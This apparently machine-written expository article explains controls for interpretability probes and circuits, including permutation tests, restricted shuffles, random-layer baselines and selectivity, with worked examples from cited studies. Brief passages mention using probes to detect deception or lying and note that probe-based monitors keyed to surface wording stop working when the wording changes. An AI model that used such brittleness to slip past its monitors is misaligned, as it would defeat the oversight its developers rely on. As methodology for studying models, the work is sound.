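# Shuffled activations and random-layer baselines as controls for probes and circuits

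## Probes, circuits and the need for controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether a sentence has a plural subject, the activations contain that information in some form. The technique took shape around 2015 in research on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent and also discusses using them to detect deceptive behaviour.

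A high score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021) illustrates this in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, by asking whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. To get a comparison, researchers run a control, which repeats the experiment with one element deliberately disrupted. Any score that remains cannot have come from that element. Shuffling activations across examples breaks their pairing with the labels, while substituting activations from arbitrary layers removes the deliberate choice of layer.

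### From a sentence to activation vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "The dogs near the gate bark", we assume each word is one token. After receiving "The dogs near the gate", the model should favour "bark" over "barks" as the next token.

The network first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention module moves information between positions, so that the position of "gate" can receive information from the position of "dogs". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position for one input text. A probe takes activation vectors as its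 input.

A layer adds its output to the vector it received. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activation vectors after layer $\ell$. Unrolling the recursion back to the embeddings $h_0$ gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

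This running sum is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with describing it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

Whatever one component adds to the sum stays there in later layers unless another component cancels it. If layer 6 adds the information that the subject is plural to the vector at "gate", a probe may find it there at layers 7, 12 and 20. The probe's success at layer 12 is therefore not evidence that anything in particular happened at that layer.

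What a probe's success shows also depends on the token position it reads from. The embedding of "dogs" already distinguishes plural from singular, since "dogs" and "dog" are different tokens. But the embedding of "gate" is the same whether the sentence contains "dog" or "dogs", so if a probe can read the plural at "gate", attention must have carried that information there.

### Training and scoring a probe

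To build a probe for plural subjects, a researcher collects sentences and labels each one, $y=1$ for plural and $y=0$ for singular. The researcher runs the network on every sentence, saves the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and sets some of the examples aside as a test set. The rest serve to fit a linear probe, here a logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

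The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the probe's output depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. For properties with more than two values, such as parts of speech, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead uses $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$, which gives one probability per value.

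There are two reasons to use a linear probe rather than a more expressive one. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, judge the evidence much better for the weak version (some concepts are linear) than for the strong one (all of them are). The second reason is that a weak probe is less able to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of them, so its success would reflect the probe's own learning. Pimentel and colleagues, as reported by Belinkov, argue instead that anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the most complex probe available.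 The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because how easily information can be read from the activations is different from how much of it they contain.

The probe usually answers "plural" when $p$ exceeds 0.5, and its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing without access to the activations, which is 50% when the two labels are equally common. If nine sentences in ten have a singular subject, always answering "singular" gets 90%, so a probe with 91% accuracy improves on guessing by only one percentage point.

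AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance across all cut-offs rather than at a fixed one. The curve plots the share of positives that the probe correctly flags against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of labels, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

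Accuracy and AUROC can disagree. Suppose a probe gives three plural sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two singular ones 0.6 and 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.5 it gets three of five right, no better than always answering "plural". But it scores the plural sentence higher in five of the six plural–singular pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The activations do help here, but the cut-off is badly placed.

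### Circuits, ablation and patching

A probe takes one vector at a time as input, whereas a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that are thought to work together to carry out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) or MLPs, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

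The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C using two heads, neither of which can do this alone. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C records B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position whose recorded token matches B, which is the position of C, and copies C to the output.

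To find circuits, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as zero or the component's average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value that the same component took on a different, carefully matched input. Both fit one formula in the survey by Barez and colleagues:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

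Here $f(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $S$ is the component or set of components under test, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation, and $M$ is a number that measures the behaviour. In the dogs example, $M$ could be the network's raw score for "bark" minus its raw score for "barks". The researcher runs "The dog near the gate", saves the output of one attention head, then runs "The dogs near the gate" with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the preference for "bark" drops, that head's output carried information about number that the prediction depended on. Patching with a matched input is a more specific test than ablation because the two sentences differ in number and almost nothing else.

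Patching every connection by hand would take too long. An automated procedure called ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching replaces the separate interventions with a gradient-based estimate, which scores all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is much faster, but the estimate can be wrong where the network responds nonlinearly.

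Researchers then test a candidate circuit in two ways. It is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is overwritten. Damage alone is weak evidence, since removing twenty heads may damage the behaviour whichever twenty they are, so Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random components of matched size. As with probes, a result that looks specific to the chosen place might appear nearly anywhere.

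### Four explanations of a high score

Belinkov expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data that trained and tested the probe. The network's computation is therefore only one possible source of a good score. If the plural-subject probe does very well at layer 12, there are at least four possible explanations.

**The probe overfits.** A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights to adjust, so with 1,000 training examples it can typically fit any labels, even random ones. Larger probes make this worse. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that they need more training data and may simply "learn the task". A clean test set exposes most overfitting, but near-copies of a sentence may end up in both the training and test sets. And if a researcher tries forty layers and reports the best test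 score, that score is partly due to chance.

**The probe reads a surface feature.** The plural sentences in the dataset might be longer, come from a different template, or mention dogs where the singular ones mention cats. The probe then generalises to test sentences with the same quirk, so more test data from that source won't reveal the problem. Hewitt and Liang worry that a probe may recognise individual words and memorise a label for each, which also improves its test accuracy because the same words recur in the test set. Their measure of this, selectivity, compares accuracy on the real task with accuracy on a task that has random labels. For a probe meant to detect lying, the surface feature might be an instruction to lie that appears in every dishonest example.

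**The probe reads information that any layer carries.** The property is present in the layer 12 activations and the probe decodes it legitimately, but a probe on layer 5 or layer 20 would have scored as well. Surface features are the obvious candidates, because the embeddings are part of the residual stream at every layer. Information that the network computes early can persist in the same way. In both cases the score is valid, but the claim that the property is specific to layer 12 is wrong.

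**The probe reads computed structure at the chosen layer.** Researchers usually hope this is true. With fixed weights, each activation is a function of the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about the property than the text does. But a layer can rearrange that information. It can carry the information that "dogs" is plural to the activation at "gate", or turn a complicated combination of clues into a single direction that a linear probe can find. Structure therefore counts as computed only relative to what the same probe could have got from the input.

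These explanations can be true at the same time. Part of a probe's score can come from sentence length and the rest from real computation, and a control then shows how much of the score is left for real computation to explain.

The across-example shuffle reassigns whole activation vectors to different examples before retraining and retesting the probe. It is meant to rule out overfitting, because if the probe still beats chance, the procedure itself must be inflating its accuracy. The random-layer baseline trains and tests the probe at randomly chosen layers, and is meant to rule out the possibility that any layer would do. In their plain form, neither control rules out surface features. An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between words and labels along with every other link, and the random-layer baseline fails because words can be decoded from most layers. Ruling out surface features takes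 a shuffle that keeps the suspect feature fixed, or a baseline that uses the text or an untrained network.

### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a reader outside the network can decode the property, not that the network uses it. Belinkov regards this gap as a main limitation of the method. It arises because the probe is trained on saved activations after the network has been trained, so its score does not depend on what the network goes on to do with them. He notes that early work largely assumed that networks use what probes can decode, and referred to the "quality" or "readability" of activations, often without defining the terms.

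For instance, attention might carry to the position of "gate" the fact that the preceding preposition was "near" and not "behind". A probe could easily decode this fact, but it is irrelevant to the choice between "bark" and "barks", and later layers may ignore it. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from a linear probe's failure that the information is absent, when the network may encode it nonlinearly.

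Testing for use requires an intervention. Amnesic probing takes the probe's own direction $w$ and removes it from the activation vector,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which the network continues from $\tilde h$ and the researcher measures what happens to its output. A large change suggests that the removed part mattered. Neither outcome is quite conclusive, as Barez and colleagues explain. The deletion may take other concepts with it and so exaggerate the effect, or the network may hold a second copy elsewhere and carry on undisturbed.

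Whether we need to show that the network uses the information a probe decodes depends on what the probe is for. An explanation of how the network chooses "bark" needs that evidence. A monitor that flags dangerous behaviour can work without it, although a monitor that relies on a surface feature will stop working when the wording changes.

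## What shuffling activations across examples can show

Shuffling activations across examples estimates what a probe would score if the activations were unrelated to the labels. Chance level is not a safe substitute, because an overfitted or heavily tuned probe may score above chance without finding a real relationship. Golland and Fischl applied such permutation tests, an older statistical tool, to classifiers of medical scans, where researchers also have many measurements on few examples.

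### The procedure, and why shuffling labels is the same thing

1. Train the probe on the real pairs of activation vector and label, and score it on held-out examples. Call this score $s_0$.
2. Draw a random permutation of the examples, and give each example the whole activation vector of another according to that permutation. The labels stay where they are.
3. Train a new probe on the mismatched pairs, with the same tuning as before, and score it on held-out mismatched pairs.
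4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times. The scores $s_1, \dots, s_B$ are the null distribution.

Shuffling moves each activation vector as a whole, so it preserves the correlations between dimensions and the proportion of each label. It breaks only the pairing between activations and labels. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this kind of test and a second one that permutes each feature separately within a class. The second tests whether a classifier exploits the dependency between features.

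Most probing studies shuffle the labels and leave the vectors alone. The two are equivalent. Write the data as pairs $(h_i, y_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$, and let $\sigma$ be the permutation, so that example $i$ receives vector $h_{\sigma(i)}$. Substituting $j = \sigma(i)$ gives

$$\{(h_{\sigma(i)},\, y_i)\} = \{(h_j,\, y_{\sigma^{-1}(j)})\}.$$

If sentence 1 receives vector 2, then vector 2 receives label 1. The left side shuffles vectors by $\sigma$, and the right side shuffles labels by $\sigma^{-1}$. Inversion is one-to-one on permutations, so if $\sigma$ is uniformly random, $\sigma^{-1}$ is too. Any given mismatched dataset is therefore equally likely under either method, and since a probe learns only from the pairs, the null distributions are identical.

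The proof assumes that the researcher splits the data at random after the shuffle. With a fixed split, shuffling vectors moves some of them from the training set into the test set, while shuffling labels leaves every vector in place. The equivalence also fails if the model that reads the activations receives another input, such as the text, because a moved vector no longer matches its text.

### From shuffled scores to a p-value

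The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the pairing carried no information:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s_0\}}{B + 1}.$$

The formula follows from a ranking argument. If the labels have nothing to do with the vectors, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so $s_0$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The chance that at most $r$ shuffled scores reach it is therefore $(r+1)/(B+1)$. Ties count against the probe, which makes the test conservative.

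With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, which occurs when no shuffled score reaches the real one. This minimum is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.0050 for 200. With 20 shuffles, $p$ falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the real score beats every shuffled score.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why both ones are needed. Without them, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores that reach $s_0$. This share is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, but a test built on it gives too many false positives. At a threshold of $\alpha$ the false positive rate is $(\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(B+1)$, which is 2/21, or 9.5%, for 20 shuffles and $\alpha = 0.05$. The problem is worse with many tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if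 no gene mattered, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. A researcher who tests every neuron of a network separately would have the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the extra one as the real pairing, added to the list of random pairings.

### Shuffling the training data, the test data or both

The procedure above shuffles everything, but many studies shuffle only the training labels, retrain, and score the result on unshuffled test pairs. The neuroimaging toolkit *MVPANI* and the paper *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) both use this method. In the paper, the accuracy of probes for 1,000 image classes fell to between 0.02% and 0.20%, against a chance level of 0.1%.

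When only the training pairs are shuffled, probe accuracy can vary more widely around chance than when the test pairs are shuffled too. Suppose the two real classes form well-separated clusters in activation space. A probe fitted to shuffled labels learns an arbitrary direction, which will sometimes separate the clusters. On real test pairs, the probe then scores well above 50%, or well below if it assigns the clusters to the wrong classes. Also shuffling the test pairs removes this source of variation, because the clusters no longer correspond to the labels.

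Freezing the trained probe and shuffling only the test data takes the least compute, because it needs no retraining. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compare this with retraining on every permutation. Freezing tests whether this particular classifier differs from chance, while retraining tests whether the procedure could have learned any classifier that does. They prefer retraining because the permutation should apply to the whole procedure, but they expect the difference to be small in practice.

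For a frozen probe we can calculate the average shuffled score without running anything. Say the probe predicts class $c$ for a share $q_c$ of the test examples, and $c$ is the true label for a share $\pi_c$. After a uniform shuffle any example has true label $c$ with probability $\pi_c$, whatever the probe predicted for it. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_c q_c\, \pi_c.$$

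If 80% of the subjects in a test set are singular and a probe also answers "singular" 80% of the time, its expected accuracy on shuffled data is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Always answering "singular" would score 0.80. A probe with an accuracy of 0.75 on the unshuffled data therefore beats the shuffled average by seven points but still scores below that constant answer. Probes retrained on shuffled data can score anywhere between 0.68 and 0.80, because strong regularisation on meaningless labels moves a probe towards always choosing the majority class.

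*Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes a null distribution that is computed without a model, by scoring shuffled labels against the real ones. When the classes are split 80/20, the average score is also 0.68. This null depends only on the class proportions, so it can't detect overfitting. The package offers retraining on shuffled labels as the alternative.

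Balanced accuracy avoids the problem of uneven labels. It is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. On shuffled data, a frozen two-class probe gets a share $q$ of one class right and $1-q$ of the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5.

### More dimensions than examples

Simple linear algebra explains why an overfitted probe can match even random labels. Put the $n$ training vectors in the rows of a matrix $H$ with $d$ columns. If $d \ge n$ and no row is a linear combination of the others, then for any labels $y$ whatsoever we can choose

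$$w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Hw = H H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} y = y.$$

The probe fits every training label exactly, whether the labels are real or shuffled. A logistic probe can do the same for two classes, because the direction $w$ separates them and scaling $w$ up drives the training loss towards zero. Training accuracy is then 100% in both conditions, so only held-out data can distinguish them.

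Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had far fewer examples than dimensions, with 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per activation vector. The prompts asked Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3.3-70B for things that mildly conflicted with its trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and answered the other 58. The probe had to predict which it would do from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

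To guard against overfitting, Jalal-Kamali penalized large weights and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. A second, nested round of cross-validation set the strength of the penalty. Jalal-Kamali then reran the whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times at each layer. Balanced accuracy on the real labels was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onward, it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, for a p-value of about 0.005.

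That p-value is the smallest possible with 200 shuffles, and it is the same for 0.74 at layer 20 as for the peak of 0.866, so it can't be used to rank layers or measure how strong the relation is. The study probed every fourth of 80 layers, and multiplying the p-value by 20 to correct for the 20 tests gives about 0.1. No layer could therefore have passed a corrected threshold of 0.05, whatever its score. Comparing the best real layer with the best layer of each shuffled run would avoid this problem. The size of the score is more persuasive here than the p-value, because a guesser's accuracy on 100 items has a standard deviation of about five points and the peak is more than 36 points above chance.

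### A probe that detects only the word "not"

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find out whether a network represents that a statement is false. The dataset has 500 true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and 500 false ones made by inserting "not", such as "Paris is not in France". The probe learns a direction that responds only to the word "not".

A probe that detects the word "not" scores 100% on the real pairs. After a shuffle, about half the vectors with "not" are labeled "false" and half "true", so the same rule scores about 50%, and a retrained probe can't find a better one. With 200 shuffles, $p \approx 0.005$. A text search for "not" would have produced the same numbers without the network.

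The test has worked correctly here. Its null hypothesis is that activations and labels are unrelated, and in this case a word relates them. The hypothesis is false whenever a surface feature correlates with the label and can be decoded from the activations. A drop to chance accuracy after shuffling therefore shows that the original association was real, but doesn't identify its source. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), claiming that a network computes a concept because the concept is linearly decodable is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

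*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict correctness in medical question answering. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.710 to 0.770 with real labels, while the mean over all layers was 0.488 with shuffled training labels, although the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. This drop does not rule out a spurious feature, though the paper concludes that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states". If the models tended to fail on longer questions, a probe that used only question length would also fall to near chance with shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) interprets the control more narrowly. It uses shuffled labels to check the association between labels and representations, and a separate classifier given only text features to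 measure what surface wording could predict.

Jalal-Kamali's study shows how much can remain unexplained after a probe passes a shuffle control. An identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had not produced any of the responses, predicted the larger model's behaviour with 0.72 balanced accuracy. The prompts that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. Only the remaining 14 points could reflect something particular to the larger model, and Jalal-Kamali notes that some of those may come from a more detailed reading of the same prompt.

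To test whether the model used the information, the study took the difference between the average activations of the two classes at layer 40 and removed that direction at every layer. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction instead left them at 19 and 23.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) addresses a different concern, that high-dimensional activations might let a probe separate any two sets of examples. Hong and Quan trained probes on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to tell from activations at the last text token whether the model had received a real image or a black one. At the best layer, balanced accuracy was at least 0.99 in all nine models. For the control, they took 1,000 activation vectors from real images only, randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1, and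 fitted the same probe. In the three models tested this way, mean accuracy across layers was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

So the probe cannot separate arbitrary sets. Hong and Quan drew only one random labelling, which gives no null distribution or p-value, and the layers don't count as independent repetitions because they share that labelling. With 1,000 examples and a gap between 0.53 and 0.99, more draws would hardly change the conclusion. This control doesn't explain why the score is high, however. A black image differs from a photograph before the network processes either, and in eight of the nine models the probe separated the two with at least 0.996 accuracy from the first layer. Hong and Quan therefore claim only that the hidden states register the missing image, not that the models use this when they answer.

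### Exchangeability, duplicated templates and leaking folds

The ranking argument behind the p-value assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, every reassignment of the labels is as likely as the actual one. Probing datasets often violate this assumption because researchers generate many examples from a few templates.

A dataset could contain 50 sentences, each in 20 near-identical versions, with one coin toss per sentence deciding the label of all its versions. The labels are then unrelated to the sentences' content. But a random split puts versions of every sentence in both the training and the test set, so a probe can memorise the 50 sentences and score close to 100% on held-out data. Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually gives versions of the same sentence conflicting labels, so memorising no longer helps and the shuffled scores drop to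 about 50%. The p-value is therefore 0.005, even though the original labels were random.

The shuffle went wrong because it broke two links at once, the one between vectors and labels and the one among the labels of near-copies. One remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole sentences, so that all 20 versions keep a common label. Memorising then works as well in the shuffled runs as in the real one, and the p-value is no longer small. Another is to keep all versions of a sentence in the same fold, which brings the real score down to about 50%. It is best to do both, since grouped folds correct the score and whole-group shuffles correct its null distribution. (Shuffling within groups that share a feature is something else, and tests for information beyond that feature.)

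*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same principle to labels that change from token to token. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences instead of shuffling individual labels. On one of its tasks, the real probes scored 1.000 and the control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 achieved by guessing from token position alone. The shuffle preserved any relationship between position and label, so the control score already included its effect.

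The choice of unit also affects how far the null scores spread. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests probes on networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In its dementia tests, it shuffles diagnoses between participants. A probe trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUROC of 0.670, where chance is 0.5, but the reported p-value of 0.099 means that nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106. Treating each participant's many recording segments as independent would probably have made the null distribution much narrower and the result falsely significant.

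The correct unit to shuffle depends on how the data arose, and a larger unit is not always right. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) uses classifiers to check statistical simulations. Its examples come in batches, and labels are exchangeable only within a batch, so shuffling within batches gave valid p-values but shuffling across them did not.

Leakage can even push a score below chance. In one of Hong and Quan's models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe for black images scored 0.19 in the earliest layer and reached 1.00 by layer 4. Chance for balanced accuracy is 0.5, although they describe the starting value as chance. In this model the image reaches the text only through cross-attention, so before the first cross-attention layer a question should have the same activation vector whether it is paired with the real image or a black one. If the training set contained one copy of the question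 labeled "real image", the probe would have misclassified the held-out copy labeled "black image". This would explain a score this far below 0.5, and keeping both copies in one fold would remove the effect.

Labels can also leak through decisions made before the split. Suppose a researcher ranks all 8,192 dimensions by their correlation with the labels of all 100 examples, keeps the best 50, and only then cross-validates. The test labels have influenced the choice of dimensions, so even random labels will yield a score well above chance. Shuffling reveals this only if every run repeats the selection, because the null scores are then inflated too. If the researcher selects once with the real labels and shuffles afterwards, the null scores stay near 50%. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* repeated feature selection and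 tuning in each of its 1,000 permutations.

Exchangeability can also come from the design of an experiment, and a shuffle then supports a stronger conclusion. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method requires that nobody could tell the suspect questions from the comparison questions by their text alone. The only exact way to ensure this is to split a pool of questions at random before training and put one half into the training data, so that surface features differ between the halves only by chance. If a probe then separates the halves and the shuffled probes do not, the difference must have come from training, which no shuffle could have established for the sentences with "not".

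### Refitting a ridge probe with one multiplication

Retraining is the expensive part of the test. For 24 layers plus the embeddings, five folds and 1,000 permutations, Braun's protocol would need 125,000 separate fits. It avoids them by using ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts labels of $+1$ and $-1$ by minimising $\lVert Hw - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

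$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y.$$

The probe's score for a held-out vector $h_i$ is then

$$h_i^\top w = \left[\, h_i^\top (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top \right] y.$$

The bracket holds one number per training example and contains no labels. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the activations. We can compute these weights for every example, each time using an $H$ that leaves out the example's own fold, and store them as the rows of an $n \times n$ matrix $S$, with zeros for examples in the same fold. All the held-out predictions together are $Sy$. For shuffled labels $y^{(b)}$ they are

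$$\hat u^{(b)} = S\, y^{(b)}.$$

This is exactly the result that retraining on the shuffled labels would give, and computing it takes one matrix-vector product. For 100 examples, that is 10,000 multiplications per shuffle, however long the activation vectors are. According to Braun, the permutation stage for 2,000 examples, 24 layers and 1,000 permutations takes seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

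The shortcut also keeps the variation from fitting the probe. In Braun's simulations without any real effect, tests that resampled the examples but held the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, against a target of 5%. Permutation tests that refitted the probe stayed between 2.0% and 2.5%.

However, the matrix $S$ must not depend on the labels. Standardising the activations doesn't use the labels, but choosing $\lambda$ with them makes $S$ depend on them. The solution is to compute one matrix for each candidate $\lambda$ and repeat the choice of $\lambda$ in every shuffled run. Folds that balance the two classes also depend on the real labels, and the simplest fix is to draw the folds without using the labels.

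## Shuffles that hold surface features fixed

An ordinary shuffle breaks every link between activations and labels, so it cannot show whether a probe detects a concept or a word that usually accompanies it. A restricted shuffle preserves the link between the label and a suspect feature, such as token position. The researcher groups examples that share the same value of the feature and exchanges whole activation vectors only within each group. (Exchanging the labels instead gives the same null distribution, as with the ordinary shuffle.) If the probe scores higher on the real pairs than on the shuffled ones, the feature alone cannot explain its score.

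Write $f$ for the feature. The ordinary shuffle tests whether $p(h, y) = p(h)\,p(y)$. The restricted shuffle tests whether

$$p(h, y \mid f) = p(h \mid f)\; p(y \mid f),$$

which means that among examples with the same $f$, the activation vector carries no information about the label.

### Two positions with different label rates

Take 200 activation vectors, half from position 1 and half from position 2, with these labels:

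| Position | Label 1 | Label 0 | Best constant answer | Accuracy of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% |

The labels are balanced overall, so guessing gets 50%. A probe that detects only the position gets 80%. An ordinary shuffle leaves each position with about 50 labels of each kind, so the position probe falls to about 50%. Its real score is then 30 points above the null, although it has learned only each vector's position. A shuffle within positions leaves 80 ones at position 1 and 20 at position 2, so the position probe still gets 80%, and another probe has to beat that score to show that it detects more than position.

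If a probe gets 90% on the real pairs, it must be using something that varies between examples at the same position. The ten-point gap doesn't measure how much the probe relies on position, though, because a probe that ignored position could also score 90%.

Beating this null leaves all other surface features as possible explanations. We could hold several fixed at once, but the groups then shrink and soon leave little to exchange. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, of which $k_g$ have label 1, the number of distinct labelings is

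$$\prod_g \binom{n_g}{k_g}.$$

Shuffling labels within five groups of two examples, where each group has one label of each kind, can produce only $2^5 = 32$ labelings, so no p-value can be smaller than 1/32, or about 0.03. Features such as sentence length need wider groups, say 10 to 14 words, and any relation between length and label within a group could still explain the result.

The dataset from the previous section, where every false statement contains "not", is an extreme case. Grouping by the presence of "not" produces one group with only false statements and one with only true ones. Exchanging labels within each group changes nothing, so every shuffled score equals the real one and $p = 1$. No shuffle of these data can separate the word from falsity, so the researcher needs false statements without "not" and true statements with it.

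### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang introduced this kind of control to probing in 2019 to test whether word identity could explain a probe's accuracy. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dogs" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the random tags in proportion to the frequency of the real ones so that both tasks had a similar mix of labels.

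A probe can learn such a task only by memorising a tag for each word, since grammatical knowledge doesn't help. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on the real tags still at 97.2%. Dropout, the usual method for restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

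The larger probe's errors are consistent with this explanation. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, the word's plural ending and its status as a name, into a distinction that the activations did not encode. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Shuffling the tags token by token would instead have given each occurrence of "dogs" its own tag. With no consistent tag for each word to memorise, even the larger probe would have done little better than always choosing the most frequent tag.

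The control task also differs from a shuffle within each word. If "love" occurs 100 times, 60 times as a verb and 40 times as a noun, a shuffle within the word preserves those proportions, so a probe that recognises only the word can get 60% by always predicting "verb". The control task gives all 100 occurrences the same random tag, so the same probe can get 100%. The within-word shuffle shows how accurate a probe can be using only how often each word takes each tag, while the control task shows how well the probe can learn an arbitrary tag for each word.

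So we can't divide the score into 26.0 points from grammar and 71.2 from memory, because the probe may not have memorised anything to solve the real task. In a second task, a probe with one hidden layer had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. It got 92.3% on real sentences and 93.0% on the control. Its selectivity was therefore −0.7, which can't be a measure of how much syntax ELMo contains, since that amount can't be negative.

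Selectivity is more useful for comparisons. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and earlier studies had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang propose that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the words' identities to guess their tags. Their data don't prove this, but they show that a 0.6-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence about which layer represents parts of speech better.

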